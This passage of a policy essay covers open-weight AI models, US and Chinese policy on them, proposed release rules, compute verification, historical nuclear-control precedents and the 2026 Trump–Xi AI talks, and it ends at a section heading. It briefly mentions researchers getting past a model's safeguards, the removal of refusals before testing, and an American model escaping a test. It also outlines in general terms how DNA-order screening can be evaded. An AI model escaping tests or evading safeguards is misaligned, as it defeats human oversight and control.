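The Trump administration has supported open-weight models since its 2025 action plan. The success of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made that position awkward, because the best open-weight models were Chinese. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes how officials looked for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, including procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings. The Commerce Department had considered going further in 2025 by putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Lawfare reports that one proposal would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

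The industry replied with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), the open letter dated 24 July that also defended distillation. More than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed it alongside Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that outsiders can find flaws in an open model, and that relying on a few closed providers would create single points of failure.

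The letter's point about defenders resembles Commey's, but the letter doesn't compare what defenders would gain with what opportunists would gain. Many signatories also have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and DoorDash, another signatory, uses Kimi for some internal tasks. Anthropic, which earns its money from closed models, didn't sign. Commey thinks a company's preference for open or closed models is a poor guide to the public interest, because a closed developer profits from exclusive access, while an open one can win users and leave others to bear the harm from misuse.

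People in this dispute confuse at least three policies, each of which faces different objections. Washington could stop American companies from publishing model weights, stop Americans from using Chinese models, or try to stop Chinese companies from publishing their weights.

Ending American releases would do little to keep capabilities from criminals as long as Chinese open models are better. Just Security argues that it would also push the world's users towards Chinese models, since most governments, universities and startups can't afford to train their own. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this, and also argues that export controls on open models fail to achieve their aims. If Ball is right, open release spreads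 capabilities faster but slows progress at the frontier, which people worried about superintelligence might welcome.

A ban on using Chinese models would restrict companies that obey the law but hardly affect an attacker who runs the weights in private. It might still reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers. The liability proposal could do slightly more against misuse, because an attacker without the hardware to run the models has to find a hosting company, and fewer American companies would offer them. Hosts in other countries could still do so.

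The third policy would do most to slow the spread, but the United States has no direct way to carry it out. Sanctions might persuade a Chinese company to close its models, but they might equally remove its last reason to care what the US government wants.

Some writers oppose banning open models but still want precautions. Tech Policy Press calls a ban a "terrible idea" but argues that developers should reduce foreseeable risks before release, whether their models are open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also seeks a middle position, although it acknowledges that users can remove safeguards.

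Removable safeguards can still be useful. In the baseline case, Commey assumes that they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13 per cent less useful to defenders. The 62 per cent figure may be too high, given how easily Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. But those researchers were trying hard, and a casual user may give up after one refusal.

### What Washington has done since August

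On 4 August, the White House showed leading AI companies its plan for testing advanced models before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the plan asks companies to voluntarily submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and exempts American open-weight models unless their capabilities jump. Early testing matters more for open models because nobody can recall them, though the exemption makes some sense while they are weaker than closed ones. Officials would also have to notice a jump before the weights were public, and testing is the obvious way to do that.

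The firmest action against Chinese AI applies to the government's own computers. In October, the Department of Homeland Security published an order to remove DeepSeek's products, and third-party services that use them, from civilian agencies' systems (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, 19 October 2026). The order dates from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. It does not apply to private computers (Udinmwen, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026). China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", in the words of Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

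Officials have been more cautious with private companies. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that no Chinese open-weight developer had been added to the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. In November, the administration was considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a way to "name and shame" these companies without angering industry or Beijing. One likely target is Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb says it runs such models only through approved American providers.

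None of these measures has yet made Chinese models unpopular. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese, and a US government website had deployed an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. The measures address dependence and data security far more than misuse. Requiring websites to disclose their use of Chinese models, for example, does not affect an intruder who runs GLM-5.3 on hijacked computers.

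The administration's other November measure might affect the spread more. It restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Such rules could delay training of the next Chinese model, but they can't withdraw weights Chinese companies have already published.

### Beijing may restrict releases for its own reasons

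The Chinese government can order Chinese companies not to publish their models, which Washington can't do. In mid-2026 its commerce ministry discussed this with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The proposed limits would cover foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, and might apply only to future ones. The officials had not settled the details or decided whether to go ahead.

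A group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a more detailed, three-tier scheme in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to register them. More advanced technology would need a security review. Developers would be barred from releasing the most sensitive frontier models, or allowed to release them only within China.

The talks did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3's weights on 27 July or Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3's the following month. Both companies would lose users abroad under strict limits, which would also undercut Beijing's policy of promoting open-source AI in the developing world.

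Beijing's motives have more to do with rivalry than with misuse. Officials want to keep valuable technology at home, and they fear that Washington could use Mythos against China. A model withheld for those reasons would be as hard for a criminal to download as one withheld to prevent misuse. If both governments guarded their best models out of mutual suspicion, they could therefore slow the spread somewhat without agreeing on any rules. But Beijing might also keep the models for its own hackers, and the public would know less about what the models could do.

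### If leading developers stop publishing

Capabilities that are already public would stay public. People could also keep improving the models they had downloaded, as the makers of Cursor did when they built a coding model on a version of Kimi. But new frontier abilities might no longer become public within months.

The effect would vary between groups. Suppose foreign open-weight releases account for 0.40 of each group's rate in Commey's model, and are the opportunists' only route to a substitute. If most developers stopped publishing and that 0.40 fell to 0.10, each group's chance of having a substitute within two years would change as follows.

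| Group | Releases continue | Most releases stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated adversaries | 85% | 73% |
| Defenders | 75% | 55% |
| Opportunists | 55% | 18% |

In this invented case, a halt would mainly protect people from opportunists and would do little to stop a determined state. Defenders would lose more than sophisticated adversaries would, unless closed developers gave defenders access through programmes like Glasswing.

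American companies can't produce this result alone, because most of the capable open models are Chinese. A Chinese limit on open releases could have a large effect, but Meta, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI in the US and Mistral in France would still publish open models. If their models are a year behind the frontier, a halt by Chinese companies would lengthen the lag between the frontier and the best open models to about a year.

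Falling compute requirements would further limit the delay. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute could reproduce an ability about two and a half years after it first appeared, if it knew the methods. Its government would then face the same choice about release. A halt among the leaders would therefore probably delay the spread of an ability by years at most. That could still be enough time for water companies and hospitals that need a year or more to repair their systems.

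Critics who say that dangerous capabilities have already spread are describing the results of past releases, and developers may not keep releasing such models. The choice of whether to release remains most open in biology, where nobody has shown that a downloadable model gives a beginner substantial practical help in building a weapon. If a future closed model does give such help, developers with similar models will still be able to decide whether to publish them. Nobody can make that decision about GLM-5.3 any longer, because it has already been released.

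## What a common human approach would require

Developers who could publish the next dangerous model work in several countries, so keeping it closed would take agreement between their governments. The last step of the argument against the race is that governments should go further and treat dangerous AI as humanity's problem. This is a claim about both whose harm counts and what rival states can achieve together.

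### Whose harm counts

The best-known statement of the moral claim is *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), on the hydrogen bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists signed it. It asked readers to put aside their quarrels and think of themselves as members of one species: "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest." Applied to AI, this means that a death in a Lagos hospital after a cyberattack counts as much as one in Chicago or Shanghai.

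The usual reply is that governments owe special duties to their own citizens, whom they tax and sometimes conscript, and who can fairly expect protection in return. But these duties don't make harm to foreigners irrelevant. Most people think the duty not to injure strangers is stronger than the duty to help them. A government might be entitled to refuse to pay for a foreign hospital's defences, but still be wrong to let a company at home publish a tool that breaks them.

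Suppose a government counts a unit of harm abroad as *w* units at home. A measure that costs *C* and prevents harm *H* at home and *A* abroad is then worthwhile if

*H* + *wA* > *C*.

The manifesto implies that *w* is 1, while a purely selfish government sets it at 0. Suppose that helping a poorer country's hospitals repair their software costs 10 and prevents 40 units of harm there and 4 at home, because the same gangs attack both countries. The selfish government refuses, since it counts only the 4. But a government would accept if it gave foreigners just over 15 per cent of the weight it gives its citizens, so people who disagree a lot about special duties to fellow citizens could still support the same programme.

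### How far self-interest goes

The manifesto also appealed heavily to self-interest. Its signatories complained that "mankind" feels vague and abstract, and that people scarcely realise the danger is to themselves and their children. This appeal was almost enough for hydrogen bombs, because the signatories feared that a war might kill everyone.

The dangers of AI do not fall evenly on all countries. An engineered pathogen would cross borders, so Beijing has selfish reasons to want American companies to be careful about whose DNA orders they fill. But a hacking model does the most damage where defences are weakest, and rich countries could protect themselves and leave others exposed. Both powers therefore have selfish reasons to set up emergency lines, early warning of outbreaks and mutual limits on abilities they both fear. Self-interest gives them much less reason to pay for other countries'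 defences, unless attacks there spill over or those governments have something to offer in return.

### An agreed list and shared tests

Governments can't jointly restrict dangerous capabilities until they agree on what those capabilities are. A usable list of them would name specific tasks, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, or helping a beginner complete laboratory work that similar beginners fail without the model. It would also set the test for each task and the score at which restrictions begin. The national institutes that already test models could do this work, but they would need a Chinese counterpart, and Washington and Beijing would each have to trust the other's results.

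No binding treaty contains such a list. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies the Council of Europe's September 2024 convention as the only binding international treaty on AI. The convention covers AI systems in general and creates no duty aimed at the most capable general-purpose models. According to Özcan and colleagues, companies' own standards differ so much that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

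Shared tests can fail because small choices in how they are run change the result. When Japan's institute corrected its settings, GLM-5.3's score for writing exploits rose almost fourteenfold. A government that wanted a national company's model to pass could leave such a mistake uncorrected. Developers can train their models on published tests, but governments have to take each other's word about secret ones. A precise list of the biological tasks that matter most would also help an attacker. Two rival institutes could test the same model separately with private questions and compare only the scores. This would make cheating harder but would not fully solve the problem.

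### A common rule on release

Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only when they can show that the risks are manageable, with stricter demands for more capable models. A simple version could have three levels. Developers could publish a model at once if it had no listed capability. If it had a hacking ability that defenders could prepare for, they would give defenders access first and publish later. They would keep a model closed if it gave substantial practical help with biological weapons. China, the United States, France and any other country with a capable developer would have to enforce the rule on their own companies.

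Testers would have to judge what users could turn the model into, as well as how it behaved at release. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often missed the change. So testers should remove a model's refusals before measuring what it can do. Licence terms are a poor substitute for this testing. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used them for that purpose.

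A single developer can defeat the rule by breaking it, so it needs to cover what happens after a breach. If an equally capable model is already public, keeping the others closed may mainly hurt defenders. But if every breach automatically freed everyone else to publish, a government that disliked the rule could end it by letting one company publish. A better rule would let other developers publish models only up to the level of capability that had already become public, and would penalise the country responsible for the breach.

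### Checking that others comply

Other governments would usually notice a breach of the release rule, because weights published for everyone are public. Checking that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model is much harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what inspectors would have to do: watch known data centres, track new chips and find chips that are already hidden.

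Watching and tracking AI hardware looks feasible because so few companies can make it. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and, as a last resort, cut the power there.

Hidden chips are the weak point. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with spies and sales records could presumably find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten consider whether the methods would work, but not whether states and companies would tolerate them.

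On-site inspection is possible now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it takes too much labour for continuous monitoring. The strictest inspections, designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible. Governments could start practising with simpler checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours of data centres in which a remote auditor tells the person with the camera where to go. These tours would first help enforce American export controls and might later support an international agreement, though Chinese officials may well distrust tools that the United States developed to keep chips from China.

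An agreement that also limited research would be harder still to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods. About half of the new techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100 chips, and no known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need far more hardware.

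It would also need people willing to report violations. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes whistleblowers valuable. The US financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could also offer asylum to informants' families. Whistleblowing will become less effective as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will know enough to report violations.

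### Defence for everyone

Defence is the only requirement that would still help if all the restrictions failed. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that it should come first. Governments can monitor frontier AI development, because only a few organisations can afford the largest computing clusters. But the level of ability an AI needs to help a novice attack a power grid is fixed, and the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling.

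Toner asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear bomb required less uranium every year. Officials would start by guarding enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Permanently trying to keep dangerous AI from everyone would likewise become more intrusive and less effective over time.

She proposes to use the delay before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to make society harder to hurt. Restricting a model for a while lengthens this preparation time, and so does predicting what the next models will be able to do. If defenders need *D* months, the lag is *L* months and researchers give *F* months' warning before the capability first appears, people are exposed for

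*E* = max(0, *D* − *L* − *F*) months.

With repairs that take 12 months and a lag of six, four months' warning reduces the exposure from six months to two.

For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of power and water systems, building new defensive tools with the best models, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Programmes like Glasswing could give foreign and smaller organisations early access to those models too. Poorer countries would also need engineers and money from richer governments and software companies to install security fixes.

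For biology, her examples include better vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment, disease monitoring and screening of DNA orders. To screen an order, a DNA company compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. A determined customer could look for a company that doesn't screen, split an order between several companies, or buy a machine that makes DNA. Every country with such companies would therefore need similar rules, and the companies would need a way to compare suspicious orders.

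Toner admits that adaptation might fail if several new threats arrived at once, or if the delay turned out to be too short. She also doubts that it would work against an AI system that people could no longer control. Her argument for adaptation still weakens part of the case for a common approach, because a state government or a software company can start building defences without waiting for a treaty. International cooperation matters most where a gap in one country's defences endangers other countries, as with the screening of DNA orders.

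### A share for other countries

Washington and Beijing could not track chips alone. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three big memory makers are South Korean. Countries without these industries matter too, because they could host a hidden data centre or a website that distributes forbidden weights.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offers one precedent for winning other countries' support. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. An AI agreement could offer cheap access to closed models, a supply of compute, and a vote on the list of dangerous capabilities. The access would have to be dependable. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers, which gave foreign governments a good reason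 to prefer models whose weights they could keep.

Sharing technology is risky. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Sharing access to a closed model is safer, because its developer can monitor use. Giving every member a veto over the list could also delay updates until long after the models had changed. Some governments have little policy to build on. In South Africa, the *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* study found no law, official guidance or strategy that met its criteria, and the government had withdrawn the only candidate, a draft national policy, in April 2026.

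### If defence cannot catch up

For some inventions, adaptation might never be enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning a mix of benefit and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

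Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. No government could collect all the glass and metal, and a few people would use the method however severe the punishment. If even one person in a million were willing to use it, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed. At present, states can't reliably stop every individual, no institution can reliably stop every state, and people's motives vary enough that some would cause mass destruction. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of over half in world output for more than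 a decade.

Bostrom's general remedy combines policing that can stop almost anyone before they act with global institutions that can compel states. In the extreme version, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. Bostrom calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. He thinks policing within countries might not be enough, because a single state that refused to watch its population could endanger everybody.

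Bostrom also warns that despots could use the surveillance to crush opposition, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He treats the hypothesis as an open question and gives no overall verdict on the remedies. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns of the downsides of relying too much on governance.

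On present evidence, hacking models are not a black ball, because defenders can repair software. Nobody has shown that a downloadable model makes a beginner capable of mass killing, either. The hypothesis is more useful as an argument about timing. A government can protect people by supervising a few dozen laboratories before something catastrophic is released, but it might have to watch everyone afterward. People who care about privacy therefore have a reason to support strict limits on the most dangerous releases. But governments that wrongly concluded they had drawn a black ball could build a surveillance system that would be very hard to dismantle, so they should demand strong evidence before building one.

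### The test of 1946

Governments once considered international control of nuclear technology on a similar scale. Early in 1946, advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. They thought inspections alone would be too weak, so the authority would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

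President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. Baruch left more of the mining to private companies and added punishments that no country could veto. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then consider controls, and they would keep the veto. In December, the UN's atomic commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

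Probably neither government wanted a deal the other could accept. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But he had already started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the plan as a whole, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. They wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe.

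Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined" and identify two obstacles that would also affect AI. The first is the order of the steps. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the United States would have learned a lot before giving anything up. A freeze on AI today would preserve the American lead, while a plan in which the leader stopped first would let China catch up. The second is that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side can endanger the other. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would find targets for bombers, and AI inspectors could learn valuable methods or how to sabotage a data centre.

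In some ways AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies develop most of it, and its military value has no obvious ceiling, whereas a country that can already retaliate gains little from more warheads. But in 1946 the United States was asked to give up a monopoly that many officials expected to keep for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry with an oxcart and American industry with a car. Even Russell wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war in those years, and wrote the manifesto only after the monopoly had ended.

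Neither country has such a monopoly in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that greater equality between the superpowers would have made a balanced bargain easier to find. The spread of AI may therefore help negotiators, though it also makes any agreement harder to enforce. Nuclear diplomacy continued after the failure of 1946. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed 22 years later, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

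### Does spread defeat treaties too?

The strongest objection to a common approach is that if capabilities spread so easily that no country can keep them to itself, a treaty can't keep them from criminals either. This is correct for models that are already public, such as GLM-5.3, because no agreement between governments will delete the copies on private servers.

The best reply is that governments can still influence capabilities that nobody has yet, because only a few developers can train the next generation of models. How long does that remain true of any particular capability? Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Suppose that the first model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and that this requirement falls by a factor of six each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate.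 A secret project to train a model with the same ability in 100 days would need the following.

| Years after the first model | Operations | H100s | Power in megawatts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 0.8 |

The project would fall below the 10-megawatt line after about seven months. A team willing to take 290 days could stay below it from the start. Tracking chips would work for longer, because it doesn't depend on the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking and monitoring to remain workable as the amount of compute falls, but they expect the search for hidden chips to become intractable. The reply is therefore strongest if tracking begins before many chips are unaccounted for.

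Governments could also slow the development of frontier AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty in which NATO members and China limit the compute used to train any model. Such a limit would not stop progress, because algorithms and data would keep improving. It would also have to be low, since a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. But a lower limit would affect many more developers and give inspectors more places to watch.

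The objection defeats a treaty that promises to contain a capability for ever, but a limit could still delay the capability while people prepare. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, a developer whose compute stopped growing would advance at a little over half the frontier's recent pace. If everyone's pace halved, a six-month lag would become 12 months, which would be long enough for defenders who needed 12 months.

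A treaty meant to gain time needs terms for its own ending. None of the arms and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed defines a success that would end the whole agreement. Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct. A government that prepared secretly before giving notice would still gain a head start.

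### Mixing rivalry and cooperation

Governments have options between pure competition and a full treaty. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to pursue safety both alone and with others, and several proposals call for competing in some areas and cooperating in others.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on rival states to deter one another's bids for dominance by threatening sabotage. It also aims to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands by tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of dangerous models and building safeguards into AI systems. Washington and Beijing could share this second aim without trusting each other, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed the spread of nuclear weapons.

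Toner thinks the measures against terrorists would fail in the long run. Chip controls can limit who builds a giant computing cluster, but they can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. The two halves of the strategy may also conflict, because a government that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres, which would make chips harder to track.

Another approach, known as "contain and verify", starts from the danger a country would still face after winning the race. Suppose that the United States built an AI able to disrupt China's control of its nuclear weapons. The United States would still be in danger if China later built one that worked against American systems even occasionally. Each country therefore has an interest in the other never getting such a system. They could agree to limit a few abilities of this kind and keep competing in everything else.

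This fits threshold capabilities well, because having a better version at home doesn't remove the threat from a worse one abroad. It also gives people who favour racing a reason to invest in verification, because even if America won, it would have to confirm that China had stopped. The weakness is that two countries can bind only themselves, so the agreement would have to include any third country, or company elsewhere, that could build the same system.

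The most cooperative option is a research institution that the rivals run together. The obvious precedent is the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, which would have done its own research and run reactors. An AI version would be the only institution allowed to train models above an agreed level of capability. Governments would learn about its work from their own scientists there instead of from satellites, and smaller countries could share in the results.

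The planners of 1946 wanted to distribute the authority's plants among many countries, so that no state could seize them all if cooperation broke down. That protection would be weaker for AI, because a country could get a whole model by copying one file of weights, while seizing a reactor would give it only that reactor. Engineers would have to divide the weights so that no country's machines ever held all of them. Even then, the scientists could take home what they had learned.

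## What governments and the public have accepted so far

The United States and China are far from running a joint research institution. Their presidents met three times between May and November 2026, and the two governments agreed in writing to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents. All other reported agreements between them rest on spoken remarks.

### Three summits in 2026

The talks began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Afterwards China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). But in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

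In September, Amodei's call for a slowdown made the US and Chinese governments suspicious of each other. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States.

Their tone had softened by 24 September, when Xi Jinping met Trump at the White House. Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control and had more reasons to cooperate on it than to compete, and Trump stressed that continued dialogue was important (Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026)). But Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

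Both governments then announced, in almost identical sentences, that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next round due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese statement calls it AI.

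Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz notes that neither government has explained which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. A stray missile is a fairly clear reason to warn a rival, but it's much less clear whether China should call Washington when a Chinese company is about to publish a model that writes exploits, or whether Washington should call Beijing when an American model escapes from a test, as one did in July.

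The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but quotes Wang Zichen, a Beijing analyst, who thought regular contact between officials could make the relationship more durable than personal diplomacy alone. The channel could also help with Chan and Graylin's worry that one government might mistake a criminal's attack for the other's.

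US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to the shared tests that a common approach would need. Even after exchanging methods, though, each country could still decide for itself what counts as a dangerous result.

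### What was said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Trump still said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the presidents discussed superintelligence but didn't define it. Since Trump's administration now uses that term for all AI, he may have meant anything from chatbots to systems far beyond human ability.

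Bessent made the most specific claim on television the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he said, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

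Under the broad rule, a person would have to take part whenever a drone chose a target, while under the narrow one, a general could approve an operation in the morning and leave AI to choose every target until the evening. Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House stated in writing that Xi and President Biden wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

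| Meeting in 2026 | Commitment | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | A government dialogue on AI | Chinese foreign ministry announcement |
| Washington, September | A dialogue, with the next round due by November | Written statements by both governments |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments |
| Washington, September | Joint efforts against misuse | Xi's remarks to Trump |
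| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military action | Bessent's remarks |

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the agreements leave out

The sentences on AI that both governments published in September don't mention open-weight models or groups outside state control. Yet a downloadable model held by such a group is the danger that a lead over China does least to prevent.

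Xi came closest to it when he told Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, later presented this as something both presidents had agreed. If they did agree, they left it out of the sentences setting up the dialogue and the channel. Misuse of AI should not be too sensitive to discuss, because the two governments already cooperate against drug trafficking, as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) notes. Open weights are harder to discuss because most of the capable open models are Chinese, so China would be the one giving something up.

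The two governments have made a small start on shared tests, one of the five requirements of a common approach. They have announced no joint list of dangerous capabilities, no rule on release and no inspections, and neither has promised to pay for other countries' defences. Still, a limited first agreement can be followed by others. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit strategic weapons, though the hotline didn't cause the later agreements. If an AI agreement also took nine years, it would come far too late for the models now in development.

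### The United Nations and China's new organisation

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality. The panel summarises the evidence on AI's risks and benefits once a year, but has no power to tell governments what to do. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against.

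The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting open to every member state. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, where China's representative promoted his country's work in helping others share the benefits of AI, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). Neither body covers military AI, and neither can inspect a laboratory or stop a release. The panel could still be useful for the list of dangerous capabilities, because governments that distrust each other's institutes might accept the judgement of 40 scientists from many countries. To do this well, it would need access to unreleased models, which developers are not obliged to give.

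China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025 and launched in Shanghai a year later. Lim and Wen (2026) write in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* that WAICO aims to promote AI as an "international public good" and give developing countries more influence over the rules. Xi attended the conference where it was launched, his first time at the event since it began in 2018, and warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices".

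Many analysts see WAICO as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. WAICO might do a good deal to share the benefits of AI, but it is less well placed to restrain dangerous releases because its founder wants open models to spread. To restrain them, it would have to be willing to judge a Chinese model too dangerous to publish, and American companies would have to accept its judgments of their own models. Pax Silica could not easily get China to accept limits, because it was built partly to reduce dependence on China.

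### Chinese criticism of the race

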